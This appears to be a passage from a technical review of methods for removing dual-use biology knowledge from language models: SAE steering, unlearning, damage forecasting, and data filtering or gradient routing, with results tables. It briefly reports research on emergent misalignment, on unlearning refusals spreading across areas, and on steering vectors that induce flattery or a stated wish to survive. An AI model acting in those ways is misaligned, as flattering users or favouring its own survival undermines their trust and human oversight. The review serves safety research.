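*CRISP* uses SAE features to choose what to suppress, then trains the suppression into the weights. It is strictly an unlearning method, but it shares the approach of selecting features. It ranks features by how many more tokens they are active on in the target texts than in the retain texts, which are general biology papers. Among the top-ranked features, it keeps those whose total activation is also much higher on the target texts. It then trains a small set of added weights to suppress these features on target texts while keeping activations on the retain texts close to their original values. The method has no gate at run time, so the altered model processes every prompt, and its behaviour depends on how well the training generalises to new texts.

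Unlike the DSG study, this one tested biology as a neighbour, with questions from MMLU's high school and college sections:

| Model | Method | WMDP biology | School and college biology | All MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | Original | 68.3 | 76.8 | 61.2 |
| | ELM | 41.4 | 62.2 | 55.3 |
| | RMU | 34.5 | 67.8 | 59.5 |
| | CRISP | 30.9 | 74.1 | 60.3 |
| Gemma-2-2B | Original | 55.3 | 55.3 | 46.3 |
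| | ELM | 27.8 | 40.5 | 35.8 |
| | RMU | 27.8 | 48.8 | 42.8 |
| | CRISP | 29.7 | 54.5 | 46.3 |

On Llama, CRISP removed 86% of the model's above-chance accuracy on the target topic and only 5% on ordinary biology. RMU removed 78% and 17%, respectively. On Gemma, CRISP removed slightly less of the target knowledge than RMU but preserved biology much better. The half of the two MMLU sections used for testing has fewer than 250 questions, so the exact gaps are uncertain, but CRISP has the advantage on both models.

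Virology was more at risk than general biology, though. The first version of Li and colleagues' method reduced virology scores to the level of guessing but left general biology mostly intact. *CRISP* gives no separate virology score. Written answers also got worse. On prompts about themes such as genetics and infection, Llama's fluency fell from 1.24 to 0.77 on a scale from 0 to 2. That was better than RMU's 0.56, but still a large drop given that the model's biology exam score hardly changed.

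### Cleaner vectors

Part of the damage from steering may come from irrelevant material in the vector. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing LLM Steering through Sparse Autoencoder-Based Vector Refinement*, built vectors for five behaviours from only 50 pairs of examples each and used an SAE to list the features in them. A language model judged from the features' descriptions that 93.6% had nothing to do with the intended behaviour. The vectors also missed more than half of the relevant features. The researchers subtracted the irrelevant part and added relevant features that were missing:

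v_refined = a₁·v − a₂·v_noise + a₃·v_useful

where a₁, a₂ and a₃ are adjustable weights. The refined vectors produced the intended behaviour more often in every case. Success rose from 20% to 34% for flattery, for instance, and from 78% to 88% for expressions of a wish to survive.

The 93.6% figure counts features, not their share of the vector's length, so it doesn't mean that most of the push was noise. It also depends on feature descriptions, which can miss what a feature does on unusual texts. The main comparison reports success and the entropy of the replies, so it shows that refined vectors succeed more often, but not that they affect other things less.

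Bhattacharyya and Rooshenas (2026), in *Steered Generation via Gradient-Based Optimization on Sparse Query Features*, measured drift more directly. Most steering adds a vector to the main stream of activations that passes from layer to layer. They intervened on the *queries* instead, the vectors that determine which earlier tokens a model draws information from. They trained an SAE for each attention head and adjusted its features step by step towards the average pattern for the desired kind of text. To measure drift, they compared the model's next-token probabilities with and without steering, using the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

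JSD = ½·KL(P_old ‖ M) + ½·KL(P_steered ‖ M), with M = ½·(P_old + P_steered)

Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. Jensen–Shannon divergence (JSD) is zero when the two distributions are identical. At the same nominal strength, steering the queries caused less drift than steering the main stream, with similar success on the task. The change in activations at later layers was 10 to 100 times smaller.

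The tasks were finding paths through a grid, writing feedback at a chosen level of difficulty and answering truthfully. Less drift overall is promising for steering knowledge too, but it doesn't establish specificity, because even a small shift in a model's predictions could fall almost entirely on the target's sibling concepts.

### How hard to push

Farrell and colleagues tested how steering strength affected the answer to one WMDP question by clamping a single feature, which responds to text about evolution and adaptation, to increasingly negative values. At 0 and −5, the model still gave the right answer with near certainty. Its confidence began to fall between −10 and −15, and by about −20 it gave a wrong answer with more than 99% confidence. More negative values had no further effect on the question, but the loss on ordinary text, tiny at first, grew by several orders of magnitude.

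This curve has a useful range, with too little effect below it and only side effects above. But a developer has to find one setting for thousands of questions, and the useful range may differ between questions. The model was also confident in the wrong answer, when a model that had lost the fact should have been unsure among the options, so steering seems to have misled it rather than removed its knowledge.

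Very strong steering can ruin a model in ways that an exam barely registers. Assogba, Cortellazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators*, steered SAE features to make models resist attempts to get round their safety training. They first allowed no measure of usefulness to fall by more than 10 points, then removed the limit. These are the results for Llama-3.1-8B, in per cent:

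| Setting | Safety | MMLU | Fluency |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 67.5 | 68.2 | 99.8 |
| Loss limited to 10 points | 74.1 | 67.4 | 95.9 |
| No limit | 99.3 | 64.4 | 0.0 |

With steering at full strength, the model kept most of its MMLU score but could no longer write readable replies to the harmful requests that the researchers used to grade fluency. This partly explains its near-perfect safety score, because unreadable replies can't help anyone do harm.

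Choosing an SAE that scores better on the usual measures may not improve the trade-off between safety and usefulness. Assogba and colleagues compared 13 public SAEs for Gemma at the same layer and found that neither sparsity nor how accurately an SAE reconstructs activations consistently tracked this trade-off. They suspect it depends instead on whether an SAE has features for the behaviour in question.

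Weak steering also has side effects, and some are improvements. Yang and colleagues found that weak steering sometimes raised scores on unrelated tests, and that reversing the vector removed or reversed the gain. General disruption would lower scores in both directions, so these effects probably come from what the vector represents. At high strength, general disruption likely contributes too. Measuring damage to a sibling concept therefore requires testing several strengths, with a random vector of the same length as a control, to help separate the effects of what the vector represents from those of general disruption.

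With DSG, the gate's threshold mattered more than the clamp value, which worked about equally well anywhere from 100 to 500. A higher threshold let more hazardous questions through, and a lower one caught more harmless ones. A developer who deploys a steered model can't retune the settings for each prompt, so *FaithSteer-BENCH* (2026) holds the configuration fixed while testing whether steering still works and whether the model's other abilities survive under stress.

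### Why siblings and parents go untested

Many steering targets have no obvious parent or sibling concepts. Refusal, for example, has no clear parent category in the way that a sparrow is a kind of bird, so researchers who steer behaviours have had little reason to test for effects on parents and siblings. Concept benchmarks could include such tests, but each of their hundreds of targets would need its own questions about its parent and siblings, and researchers would have to run every method on those questions at several steering strengths. SteerScope's more demanding tests already cover only 50 of its 500 concepts.

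The gap in the biology studies comes from how the researchers defined a side effect. They wanted to know whether the model could still answer multiple-choice questions at all, and they could test that on unrelated subjects. With biology questions, they would also have had to decide which losses are acceptable, which is harder.

The models were also small, which limits the number of questions they can answer reliably. Gemma-2-2B answered 522 of the 1,273 WMDP biology questions correctly whatever the order of the answer choices, and the older Gemma-2B only 172. If the same proportions held for MMLU's 166 virology questions, about 68 would remain for the newer model and 22 for the older. With so few questions, only a severe loss would be detectable. Capable open models have since made such a test much easier to run, and the interventions already exist. DSG still lacks a score on ordinary virology,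 measured with the threshold set on texts that a medical student might read, to compare with its 29.6% on the target.

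## Forecasting the damage before intervening

To find out how much ordinary virology a model will lose in a removal, a developer has to run the removal and test the model, then repeat this for every other method and forget set under consideration. A reliable forecast would save most of that work. It would also show whether the arrangement of concepts in an unmodified model predicts real damage, which the geometry of nested nouns only suggests.

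An early version of the problem, set out in *What Will My Model Forget?* (2024), was to predict which questions a language model would start getting wrong after being fine-tuned to correct one mistake. Researchers have since tried to forecast the side effects of unlearning and steering.

### Predicting damage from the texts

Su and colleagues found that the damage from their 100 unlearning runs decreased with distance but varied widely between subjects. They then used those runs to train a predictor. Given a forget set and an evaluation set, it predicts the damage ratio ρ, the rise in perplexity on the evaluation set relative to the rise on the forget set.

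The predictor uses 80 features of each pair. Some describe a single set, such as the length of its passages, the variety of their vocabulary and how similar they are to each other. Others compare the two sets. To compare their subjects, Su and colleagues used a small separate model to turn each passage into a vector, averaged the vectors in each set, and measured the distance between the two averages. All 80 features come from the texts, so the predictor's only information about the language model comes from the results of earlier unlearning runs. A developer with a different model or algorithm would probably have to do such runs before using the predictor.

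Su and colleagues tried ridge regression, which fits a weighted sum of the features, and two methods that combine many decision trees. In cross-validation, they trained on forget sets from eight subject clusters, predicted the damage from those in a ninth, and repeated this for each of the nine. A tenth cluster served as a final test. The scores are R², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predictions no better than always giving the average:

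| Model and algorithm | Cross-validation, best predictor | Final test, same predictor | Final test, best predictor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, gradient ascent | 0.82 | 0.57 | 0.71 |
| Llama, NPO | 0.82 | 0.56 | 0.58 |
| Llama, UNDIAL | 0.85 | 0.82 | 0.87 |
| Qwen, gradient ascent | 0.87 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| Qwen, NPO | 0.53 | 0.51 | 0.69 |
| Qwen, UNDIAL | 0.83 | 0.87 | 0.89 |

The third column is the fairest guide for a developer, who would have to choose a predictor before seeing the new subject. Forecasts for UNDIAL held up well on the new subject. Those for gradient ascent were much weaker than cross-validation suggested, and one of the three predictors scored only 0.26 on Qwen. The final test covers only one cluster, so some of these differences may be due to chance.

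The distance between the two centres was the strongest feature, and greater distance was associated with less damage. In the ridge regression, its coefficient was 33 times its standard error, compared with 20 times for the next strongest feature, the typical length of the forget passages. Su and colleagues also tested predictors that used only the relation between the centres. On Llama, the rank correlation between predicted and actual damage was 0.43 for gradient ascent, 0.35 for NPO and 0.60 for UNDIAL. With all 80 features, the correlations were 0.54, 0.56 and 0.59. Distance between the centres therefore provides much of the predictive information, and apparently all of it for UNDIAL.

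These rank correlations, where 1 means the predicted order is right and 0 means it is unrelated to the true order, conflict with others in the same study. For gradient ascent, Su and colleagues elsewhere report 0.93 using the best of the three predictors in cross-validation, but their comparison with centres alone gives 0.541 for the full predictor under what they describe as the same procedure. They do not explain the difference. The choice of model cannot fully explain it. The lower figure covers only Llama, so the higher one could come from Qwen, but UNDIAL has a similar gap between 0.591 on Llama and a range of 0.86 to 0.90 that covers both models.

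The higher figures fit the R² scores better, because an R² of 0.82 implies an ordinary correlation of at least 0.90. The lower ones might be averages of correlations within smaller groups, where the easy contrast between near and distant subjects has less effect, but that is a guess. If predicted and actual damage both followed bell curves, predictions with a rank correlation of 0.93 would order about 89% of pairs correctly, compared with about 69% at 0.54 and 50% for guessing.

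A high overall score also doesn't guarantee good forecasts among closely related subjects. Vaccination and diagnosis are both close to dual-use virology, and someone teaching medical students would want to know which is at greater risk. The predictor could score well overall by separating biology from sport and still rank those two subjects in the wrong order. It predicts changes in perplexity, not exam scores, and Su and colleagues did not test it on RMU.

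### Why nearby examples suffer

There is a theoretical reason to expect distance to matter. In *Forgetting Has Neighbors*, Polina Dolgova and Sebastian Stich begin with linear regression, where a model with weights θ predicts x·θ for an example with features x. To remove one training example x_f, gradient ascent repeatedly changes the weights so that the error on it grows:

θ ← θ + 2η·e_f·x_f

Here e_f is the current error on the removed example and η is the step size. The same step changes the prediction for any other example x_q by

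2η·e_f·(x_q·x_f)

If x_q is at right angles to x_f, removing x_f does not change the prediction for x_q. Dolgova and Stich prove that the extra squared error on x_q, compared with a model retrained without x_f, is on average proportional to (x_q·x_f)², apart from a term that shrinks as the training set grows. If all the feature vectors have length 1, an example with a cosine of 0.8 to the removed one has four times as much extra error as an example with a cosine of 0.4.

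When the forget set contains many examples, the *forget subspace* replaces the single direction. It contains every direction that a combination of the forget examples' vectors can produce. Dolgova and Stich show that a method that trains on random labels for the forget set disturbs another example through the part of that example's vector that lies in this subspace. A broader forget set would normally span a larger subspace, so more of the model's other knowledge would overlap with it.

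They also find that, in their setting, including the retained examples in training can fully restore the predictions for those examples, but not for new examples that lie partly in the forget subspace. If language models behave similarly, a retain set of virology articles would protect the facts in those articles better than other virology facts.

The experiments used image classifiers. In one, Dolgova and Stich used gradient ascent to remove half of the training images of couches. Accuracy on all the retained images was 98.6%, close to the 99.9% of a model retrained without the removed images. But accuracy on the retained couches was 66.6%, compared with 99.7% after retraining, so the loss was avoidable. When they replaced random labels with predictions from a small model trained only on similar retained images, accuracy on the retained couches was 97.4%.

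Their method includes a forecast that takes little compute. They take a single step of gradient ascent on a copy of the classifier, sort the retained images into groups by similarity to the forget set, and see which groups lose accuracy. Unlike the features used by Su and colleagues, this test depends on the model's own representations. The theory is harder to apply to language models because it assumes that each example's features stay fixed, while unlearning also changes a language model's representations.

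### Which removed facts survive

Forecasts can also address the opposite failure, in which a model still reveals what it should have lost. *A Mechanistic Perspective and Circuit-Guided Difficulty Metric for Unlearning* (2026) uses signals inside the model to score how hard each example will be to unlearn. Shah, Hu and Le (2026), in *What the "Spotless" Mind Remembers*, instead use a graph built from texts. Their framework, SKEB, covers the Harry Potter novels and United States senators between 2000 and 2010. The graph links people, places and other entities that the texts mention together, and the novels alone give 1,296 entities and 35,922 links.

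They computed nine measures of entanglement for each prompt, but only one predicted recall independently of the others:

score = Σ freq(n) · 0.85^hops(n)

The sum runs over the entities n in the prompt, where freq(n) is how often the prompt names n and hops(n) is the number of links between n and the nearest of the subject's central figures. A prompt that names many prominent characters therefore gets a high score.

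Before unlearning, four models with 2.7 to 13 billion parameters gave more correct answers to prompts with higher scores, with correlations between 0.39 and 0.51. Shah and colleagues then applied two unlearning methods. WHP, named after the study *Who's Harry Potter?*, trains the model to continue prompts about the subject with generic text. After WHP, the correlations fell to between 0.16 and 0.33. After the second method, gradient ascent with a penalty for drift on retain texts (GA+KL), the correlations were negative for both subjects and all four models, between −0.14 and −0.25.

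Shah and colleagues suggest that WHP changes what the model answers but leaves its connections between facts in place, so a well-connected fact remains easier to reach. Gradient ascent alters the weights behind each fact. A well-connected fact shares weights with many other targets, so it is damaged each time the method alters the weights behind one of them. This would explain the change of sign, which uniform suppression would not produce.

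To test whether entanglement affects recall, Shah and colleagues reworded prompts to raise or lower their entanglement scores, for example by replacing "the legislation" with the name of a bill. Raising low scores increased the share of correct answers from 0.11 to 0.69 after WHP but reduced it from 0.13 to 0.04 after GA+KL. They call this evidence of a causal link, but the rewording didn't change the model's knowledge, and naming a bill or a character also gives the model a clue. The score at least partly measures wording, since reframing one question raised its score from 1.37 to 71.2 even though it asked about the same fact.

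Some of the results conflict with the negative relation. Without rewriting, the high-scoring prompts got more correct answers after GA+KL than the low-scoring ones (0.37 against 0.13). Prompts that appealed to authority had the highest average scores, and they got more correct answers than plain questions in all eight combinations of subject and model. The sign change appears when Shah and colleagues compare prompts with the same framing, so it may be real, but it isn't reliable for ranking prompts in general.

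Their best predictor of correct answers reached an AUC of 0.834 on new prompts. AUC is the probability that the predictor ranks a random correctly answered prompt above a random failed one, so guessing gives 0.5. The data included models before unlearning, and the predictor's inputs included which method, if any, had been used on each model, so part of its success came from the drop in recall that unlearning causes. When they trained a simpler predictor on one subject and tested it on the other, the AUC was 0.65 to 0.69, which is better than chance but weak support for deciding which facts need more thorough removal.

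### When refusal disappears in one area

Narrow training can also change a model's behaviour far outside the intended area. In *emergent misalignment*, a model fine-tuned on something narrow, such as writing insecure code, starts giving malicious answers to unrelated prompts. Mushtaq, Ramakrishna and colleagues (2025), in *From Narrow Unlearning to Emergent Misalignment*, found a related effect when they made two models unlearn their refusals in a single area. They measured the change by how often the models refused test prompts in seven areas. These are the results for Mistral-7B, in per cent:

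| Area tested | Original | Cybersecurity refusals unlearned | Safety refusals unlearned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | 67 | 6 | 10 |
| Safety | 94 | 64 | 37 |
| Bias | 97 | 95 | 40 |
| Toxicity | 100 | 99 | 97 |
| Medical and legal | 46 | 40 | 17 |
| Privacy | 28 | 28 | 10 |
| Sensitive content | 23 | 24 | 17 |

Unlearning cybersecurity refusals affected mainly safety, whereas unlearning safety refusals affected almost every area. Unlearning safety refusals lowered cybersecurity refusals nearly as much as targeting them directly did. It also did more damage than unlearning cybersecurity refusals in the second model, Qwen-7B. MMLU scores fell by about a point at most in these runs, partly because the researchers rejected versions of the model that lost 3% or more on a small set of MMLU subjects.

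Mushtaq and colleagues tested whether the damage could be predicted from the original model. They derived a direction for each target from 200 prompts and compared it with activations on prompts from the other areas, at layer 5. In Mistral, the cybersecurity direction was most similar to activations on the safety prompts, while the safety direction overlapped with all the other areas. Both patterns match the spread of the damage, but with only two targets, the correlation could easily have another cause. Earlier research suggests that models refuse many kinds of request through one shared direction, so intervening on refusal in one area could affect others even if the model's knowledge of them were well separated.

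The kind of similarity may also matter. In *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026), misalignment from narrow fine-tuning spread more readily to the same task in another subject than to another task in a similar subject. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports that the effect is sensitive to minor properties of the training data, and that differences in response length explained much of what looked like a rapid recovery. A similarity score from one set of prompts might therefore fail to predict damage on another set about the same subject.

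Adding refusal examples from the affected areas to the training data repaired some of the damage. After the safety intervention, Mistral's cybersecurity refusals recovered to 70%, slightly above the original rate, but its bias refusals rose only from 40% to 57%. A developer could use a forecast to choose which areas to protect this way, but would still have to check how well it worked.

### Forecasting the side effects of steering

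Similarity is a much weaker guide to the side effects of steering. *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* reports how steering about 50 behaviours, one at a time, affected a list of 67 behaviours in three models. Between 33% and 50% of the pairs of steered and measured behaviours showed a statistically significant side effect. The cosine similarity between two steering vectors explained at most 19% of the variation in these effects, and the best of several refined measures explained 23%.

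One reason is that the cosine between two steering directions is the same in either order, while side effects can depend on which behaviour is steered. Among pairs of behaviours that affected each other, 18% to 26% did so with opposite signs. In Gemma-3-4B, steering towards thoroughness made the model disclose more uncertainty, but steering towards disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough. A symmetric measure such as the cosine cannot predict both effects. This is a reason not to rely on the advice in *Spillover-Aware Multi-Value Steering for Pluralistic LLM Alignment* (2026) to use the overlap between steering directions to identify which pairs of values will interfere most.

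A better forecast takes into account how a steering vector's effect changes as it passes through the model. The method uses ordinary text to learn how a change at one layer carries over to a later layer, and trains a probe there for each behaviour. It can then estimate, without steering the model, whether a vector would strengthen or weaken a behaviour. The estimate correctly gave the direction of the change in 68% to 78% of the cases flagged as major side effects. The size of an effect depended mainly on the behaviour it altered, since some behaviours shift easily whichever behaviour the vector is meant to change.

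Two studies from 2026 make forecasts for individual SAE features. Duan (2026), in *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects*, steered 300 features in each of four models by adding the feature's direction d to the activation h. For a small push, the change in a later feature j is approximately

Δu_j ≈ ∇u_j(h) · d

where the gradient ∇u_j(h) is the direction in activation space to which feature j is most sensitive. A direction that overlaps with many of these gradients should disturb many later features. Duan therefore recorded each feature's *spread*, the number of later features that changed by more than a threshold, along with its *stability*, how consistently it changed the model's output across texts.

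The predictors were statistics available before steering, such as how closely other features crowd around the feature's direction, how often features are active together, and the direct effect of the direction on the probabilities of output words. The table gives rank correlations between predicted and measured values. The last column shows where features with good forecasts did better than those with bad forecasts on new texts:

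| Model | Stability | Spread | Strongest single predictor | Success on new texts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2-small | 0.55 | 0.56 | Crowding | Both measures |
| Pythia-70M | 0.59 | 0.61 | Direct effect on output | Stability |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.40 | 0.38 | Length of the encoder vector | Spread, slightly |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.45 | 0.63 | Direct effect on output | Spread |

The procedure worked in every model, but the best predictor and the benefit of using it varied. On Llama, the chosen features disturbed 0.21 later features per unit of effect, compared with 0.28 for features forecast to do more damage, a reduction of about a quarter. On Gemma, the reduction was only 4%. Selection also became less reliable on Llama when its SAE was replaced with one four times as large. Duan tested different kinds of SAE in different models, so we cannot tell from these results whether the model or the SAE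 caused the differences.

The second study, *Look Before You Steer* (Khan, Channawar and colleagues, 2026), predicts the smallest steering strength at which a feature raises the refusal rate by 10 percentage points. It does not measure side effects. Features in crowded regions generally needed less strength, with a rank correlation of −0.55 in Gemma-2-9B, probably because pushing along one feature's direction also moves its neighbours. The neighbours of easily steered features were about 3.4 times as closely aligned with refusal as the neighbours of features that were hard to steer.

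The relation was weaker in Llama, at −0.27 or less. In Qwen3-8B it vanished when only features that responded to steering were counted, and in Gemma-2-2B it disappeared in a layer close to the output. A feature that looks good by this measure could also be a poor choice for precise steering. Khan and colleagues found that crowding made features easier to steer, but Duan found that it was the strongest predictor of spread in GPT-2. Khan and colleagues leave open whether the features that need the least force also cause the most damage.

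### Using a ranking without sizes

Khan and colleagues found their strongest rank correlation in Gemma-2-9B, but even there R² was only 0.03. They tested a few fixed strengths, and most features needed one of the same two or three, so there was little variation in strength to predict. Their forecast can still help someone choose which features to try first, but the right strength has to be found by testing.

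A developer planning to unlearn dual-use virology could use a ranking of related subjects by forecast damage in much the same way. If there are 40 related subjects and only enough money to write careful exams for ten, testing the ten with the worst forecasts should find more damage than testing ten at random. Su and colleagues also suggest adding retain texts for the subjects most at risk and rejecting a risky forget set before training starts. All three uses need only the order of the subjects. A mistake in the order wastes some effort, but the final test is necessary whether or not the order is right.

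To decide whether to release the altered model, the developer needs to know how far scores will fall in each subject, which a ranking does not show. The subject at the top might lose two exam points or thirty, and the one at the bottom might still lose too much. A ranking is also not enough to decide whether a gentler method is worth its weaker removal, because that depends on how much knowledge each method removes and how much damage it does. The developer should therefore also test some randomly chosen subjects with low predicted damage. Otherwise the developer would never find the cases in which the predictor wrongly forecast little damage.

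Correlation is enough for choosing what to test, as long as the next run resembles the earlier ones, but reducing the damage requires knowing its cause. If a developer rewrote the forget texts in a style unlike medical textbooks, the distance between the centres might grow and the predicted damage shrink, even though the facts to remove were just as entangled with ordinary virology. A causal test has to change the entanglement itself. Wybitul and colleagues came close by training otherwise similar models to separate biology from other subjects to different degrees. Under two of three unlearning methods, the most separated models lost about a quarter as much of the knowledge they were meant to keep.

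## Training experiments: leaving knowledge out or keeping it apart

Wybitul and colleagues could vary entanglement because they trained their own models. Controlling training also lets researchers measure unavoidable damage more cleanly, because they can compare a model that has unlearned dual-use virology against one that never read about it.

### Leaving documents out

Most public experiments of this kind have used models with fewer than two billion parameters, but the models in *Deep Ignorance* have 6.9 billion. The researchers trained them from scratch on 550 billion tokens, with and without text close to the subjects of the WMDP biology questions.

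Both filters used a blocklist of 6,178 technical terms, which a language model picked out from the papers in WMDP's biology forget set. The strong filter dropped every document with at least two of these terms, which removed about 8% of documents in the main phase of training and 9% in a shorter final phase with more scientific text. The weak filter did the same in the main phase. In the final phase, it sent the flagged documents to a classifier trained to tell hazardous papers from general biology, and dropped only 5% of documents.

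Scores are percentages. The first column uses the 868 questions that other models could not answer from the options alone. In the second column, the model rates each answer without seeing the others.

| Training data | Target, options visible | Target, options hidden | All MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 43.0 | 36.3 | 44.9 |
| Strong filter | 35.4 | 24.4 | 43.2 |
| Weak filter | 34.0 | 26.8 | 44.8 |

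Filtering removed only 42% to 50% of the margin above guessing when the answer options were visible. The strong filter removed all of that margin when the options were hidden, and the weak filter removed 84%. Some of the remaining multiple-choice score therefore probably comes from skill at spotting likely answers.

The 1.7-point drop in MMLU under the strong filter is hard to interpret. The model with the weak filter scored seven points higher than the unfiltered one on LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage. Removing virology text is unlikely to have caused that gain, so differences of a few points may just reflect variation between training runs. The filtered models were also trained on some of the remaining text more than once to reach the same number of tokens, and this repetition could hide a small loss.

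The researchers scored high-school and college biology separately, as harmless knowledge that a model should keep, and described the effects on general abilities as minor. They left MMLU's virology and medical genetics sections out of that group because those sections overlap too much with the WMDP questions. This is reasonable for a test of general biology, but it leaves out the broader subject that the targeted knowledge belongs to.

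The filter probably removed a lot of ordinary virology text, because its blocklist includes terms such as "inactivated vaccine", "memory B cells" and "immunosuppressive therapies". A student's introduction to vaccination could easily contain two of them. In a test that included ordinary web documents, the blocklist caught 98% of the target documents, but 56% of the documents it flagged were not about the target. If a model trained after such filtering were weak in ordinary virology, that would partly reflect the missing textbooks, not just the subject's dependence on hazardous knowledge. A filtered model is a good reference for unavoidable damage only if the filter removes little besides the target text.

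Another result shows more clearly how filtering differs from unlearning. The researchers wrote 1,000 questions that a non-expert could answer only with a paper's abstract at hand. Filtered models did well when the abstract was in the prompt, but models that had gone through circuit breaking, an unlearning method that scrambles activations on hazardous text, often failed even then. The filtered models lacked the facts but could still read about the subject, so a student could paste in a textbook page and ask about it. For a developer worried about misuse, this is a weakness of filtering, because the models can also read hazardous papers. The failure after circuit breaking fits the suspicion that such methods disrupt a model's processing of biology as well as its knowledge.

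Companies have also tried filtering, but have published less about how it affects neighbouring subjects. In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) used a classifier to remove harmful text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The model's margin above random guessing on a test of harmful capabilities fell by 33%, so the removal was only partial. The researchers report that beneficial capabilities survived.

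Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI had also filtered the training data of an open-weights model, "especially around hazardous biosecurity knowledge". Stella Biderman, who worked on *Deep Ignorance*, told the magazine that companies can afford such research but reveal very little about their training.

### Leaving out words

A filter that works on whole documents has to keep or drop an entire article about growing vegetables with little water, even if only one sentence mentions food poisoning. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, filtered individual tokens instead. Their models were too small to have measurable dangerous abilities, so they chose medicine as the knowledge to remove and biology as the related knowledge to keep.

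The researchers needed to label every token as medical or non-medical. They took an SAE for Gemma 2 9B and selected about 600 features whose descriptions concerned medicine. A token counted as medical if at least two of these features were unusually active on it. They then extended the label to adjacent tokens on which at least one medical feature was active, so that it covered whole phrases. Running the SAE on all the training text would have taken too much compute, so they trained a small classifier on these labels. It reads the text on both sides of a token, because a word like "virus" can be a medical term or a computer security term.

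During training, the model skips the medical tokens when it computes its loss:

L = −Σ mₜ · log p(xₜ | earlier tokens)

Here mₜ is 0 for a medical token and 1 for any other, so the model is never trained to predict medical tokens. In this version it still receives them as context, but a stricter version also replaces each one with a placeholder.

Rathi and Radford trained a series of models with 521 million parameters, removing between 3% and 50% of tokens with each filter. This allows the filters to be compared at the same level of forgetting. Among models with the same loss on medical text, those trained with the token filter predicted biology papers better than those trained with the document filter. Rathi and Radford had also removed medical words from the biology test texts, so the advantage does not come simply from knowing more medical vocabulary.

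The largest models, with 1.8 billion parameters, scored close to chance on two medical exams after filtering. Token filtering slightly reduced biology scores and had no visible effect on other sciences or on subjects outside science. The medical subjects in this study include virology, so the filtering also targeted the medical student's course. Removing a field as broad as medicine did little harm to biology, which suggests that models can learn most school and college biology without it.

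Filtering also became more effective in larger models. At 1.8 billion parameters, a model trained with the strict token filter predicted medical text about as well as an unfiltered model trained with 1/7,000 of the compute. For the document filter, the figure was about 1/30. These ratios are based on how well the models predict text, and Rathi and Radford warn that such a measure favours methods that act directly on the prediction loss. The exam scores are better evidence that the knowledge is missing.

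A broad filter also makes child concepts harder to tell apart in a model's activations. The filtered models' activations still distinguished medical text from other text almost as well as an unfiltered model's, and the researchers could train the models to refuse medical questions. But the activations were much worse at separating neurology from infectious disease. A developer who removes all of medicine would therefore find it hard to treat its branches differently later, for instance by having the model refuse questions about one branch but answer questions about another.

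### Giving the target its own weights

Filtering removes the target text from the training data. *Gradient routing*, which Cloud and colleagues introduced in 2024, keeps the text but aims to confine what the model learns from it to a small part of the network, which the developer can delete after training. When the model trains on target text, their version blocks the learning signal from passing back through the activations of the protected part. Blocking the signal also disturbs learning in the rest of the network, and some weights outside the deletable part can still learn from the target text.

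Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, changed where the block applies. Their method, *Selective Gradient Masking* (SGTM), divides the weights into a small removable set, θ_target, and the rest, θ_rest. It handles the training text in three ways:

1. For text with a target label, the model computes its updates as usual, but the method sets the updates to θ_rest to zero. Only θ_target learns from this text.
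2. For a sample of text that clearly isn't about the target, the method switches off θ_target while the model makes its predictions. The rest of the network learns to manage without it.
3. For all remaining text, training proceeds normally and both sets of weights can change.

After training, the developer sets θ_target to zero.

The normal training in step 3 allows for missing labels. To test this, Shilov and colleagues trained a model with 64 million parameters on children's stories in English and Spanish, with Spanish as the language to delete. In one run, they left a fifth of the Spanish text, 144 million tokens, unlabelled. After deletion, the model predicted Spanish about as well as an ordinary model that had seen only 965,000 Spanish tokens. Less than 1% of the unlabelled Spanish had in effect leaked into the remaining weights. The leak was smaller in larger models, at least between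 8 and 64 million parameters.

The explanation is *absorption*. Once labelled Spanish text has trained the removable weights, those weights respond strongly to Spanish, so unlabelled Spanish mostly changes them too. Absorption helps when the target is easy to tell apart from related topics. Ordinary virology is much more like dual-use virology than English is like Spanish, so the removable weights might absorb some ordinary virology too, and the model would lose it when the developer deletes them.

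Shilov and colleagues tested the method in a setting closer to that case by training models with 254 million parameters on English Wikipedia. The target was biology, which made up 3.7% of the tokens. In each layer, they reserved one of 32 attention heads and 64 of 4,096 hidden units for biology. For comparison, they trained other models on filtered data. A weak filter removed the biology articles, and a strict filter also removed articles on medicine and health, chemistry, and earth and environment. All models trained for the same number of steps.

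A raw loss is hard to interpret, so the researchers fitted a curve to four unfiltered models of different sizes:

loss = a · C^(−b)

where C is the compute used in training. The curve gives the compute that an unfiltered model would need to reach any given loss. The *compute penalty* is how far that amount falls below what the unfiltered model actually used. A penalty of 40% means that the altered model predicts the text about as well as an unfiltered model with 60% of the compute.

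| Method | Biology (target) | Adjacent subjects | General subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak filter | 95% | 7% | −10% |
| Strict filter | 96% | 67% | −15% |
| SGTM | 99% | 38% | 5% |

The filtered models did better than the unfiltered one on general subjects because more of their training was on those subjects. This complicates the weak filter's result on adjacent subjects, which is the closest thing here to a measure of unavoidable damage. If the extra training helped medicine and chemistry as much as it helped history and culture, the loss in medicine and chemistry from removing biology articles was closer to 15% than 7%. Either figure is far smaller than the 95% loss on biology. But the models were still trained on some biology inside medical articles, so a perfect filter would probably have caused a larger loss in adjacent subjects.

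SGTM's advantage depends on what a developer wants. Shilov and colleagues emphasise that, of two models equally good on adjacent subjects, the one trained with SGTM is worse at biology. Its finished model predicts biology as well as an unfiltered model trained with 1% of the compute, compared with 5% for the weak filter. That difference could matter a great deal if the knowledge is dangerous. But SGTM's penalty on adjacent subjects is 38%, five times the weak filter's.

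They interpret the 38% as a sign that absorption worked, meaning that the model learned medicine from medical articles but little of the biology in them. That is plausible, since the figure lies between those of the two filters, but collateral damage would produce a similar figure. Loss on a medical article is averaged over every word, so it cannot show whether the model lost the cell biology or the advice to patients. Exam questions could distinguish the two, but models of this size are too weak to answer them.

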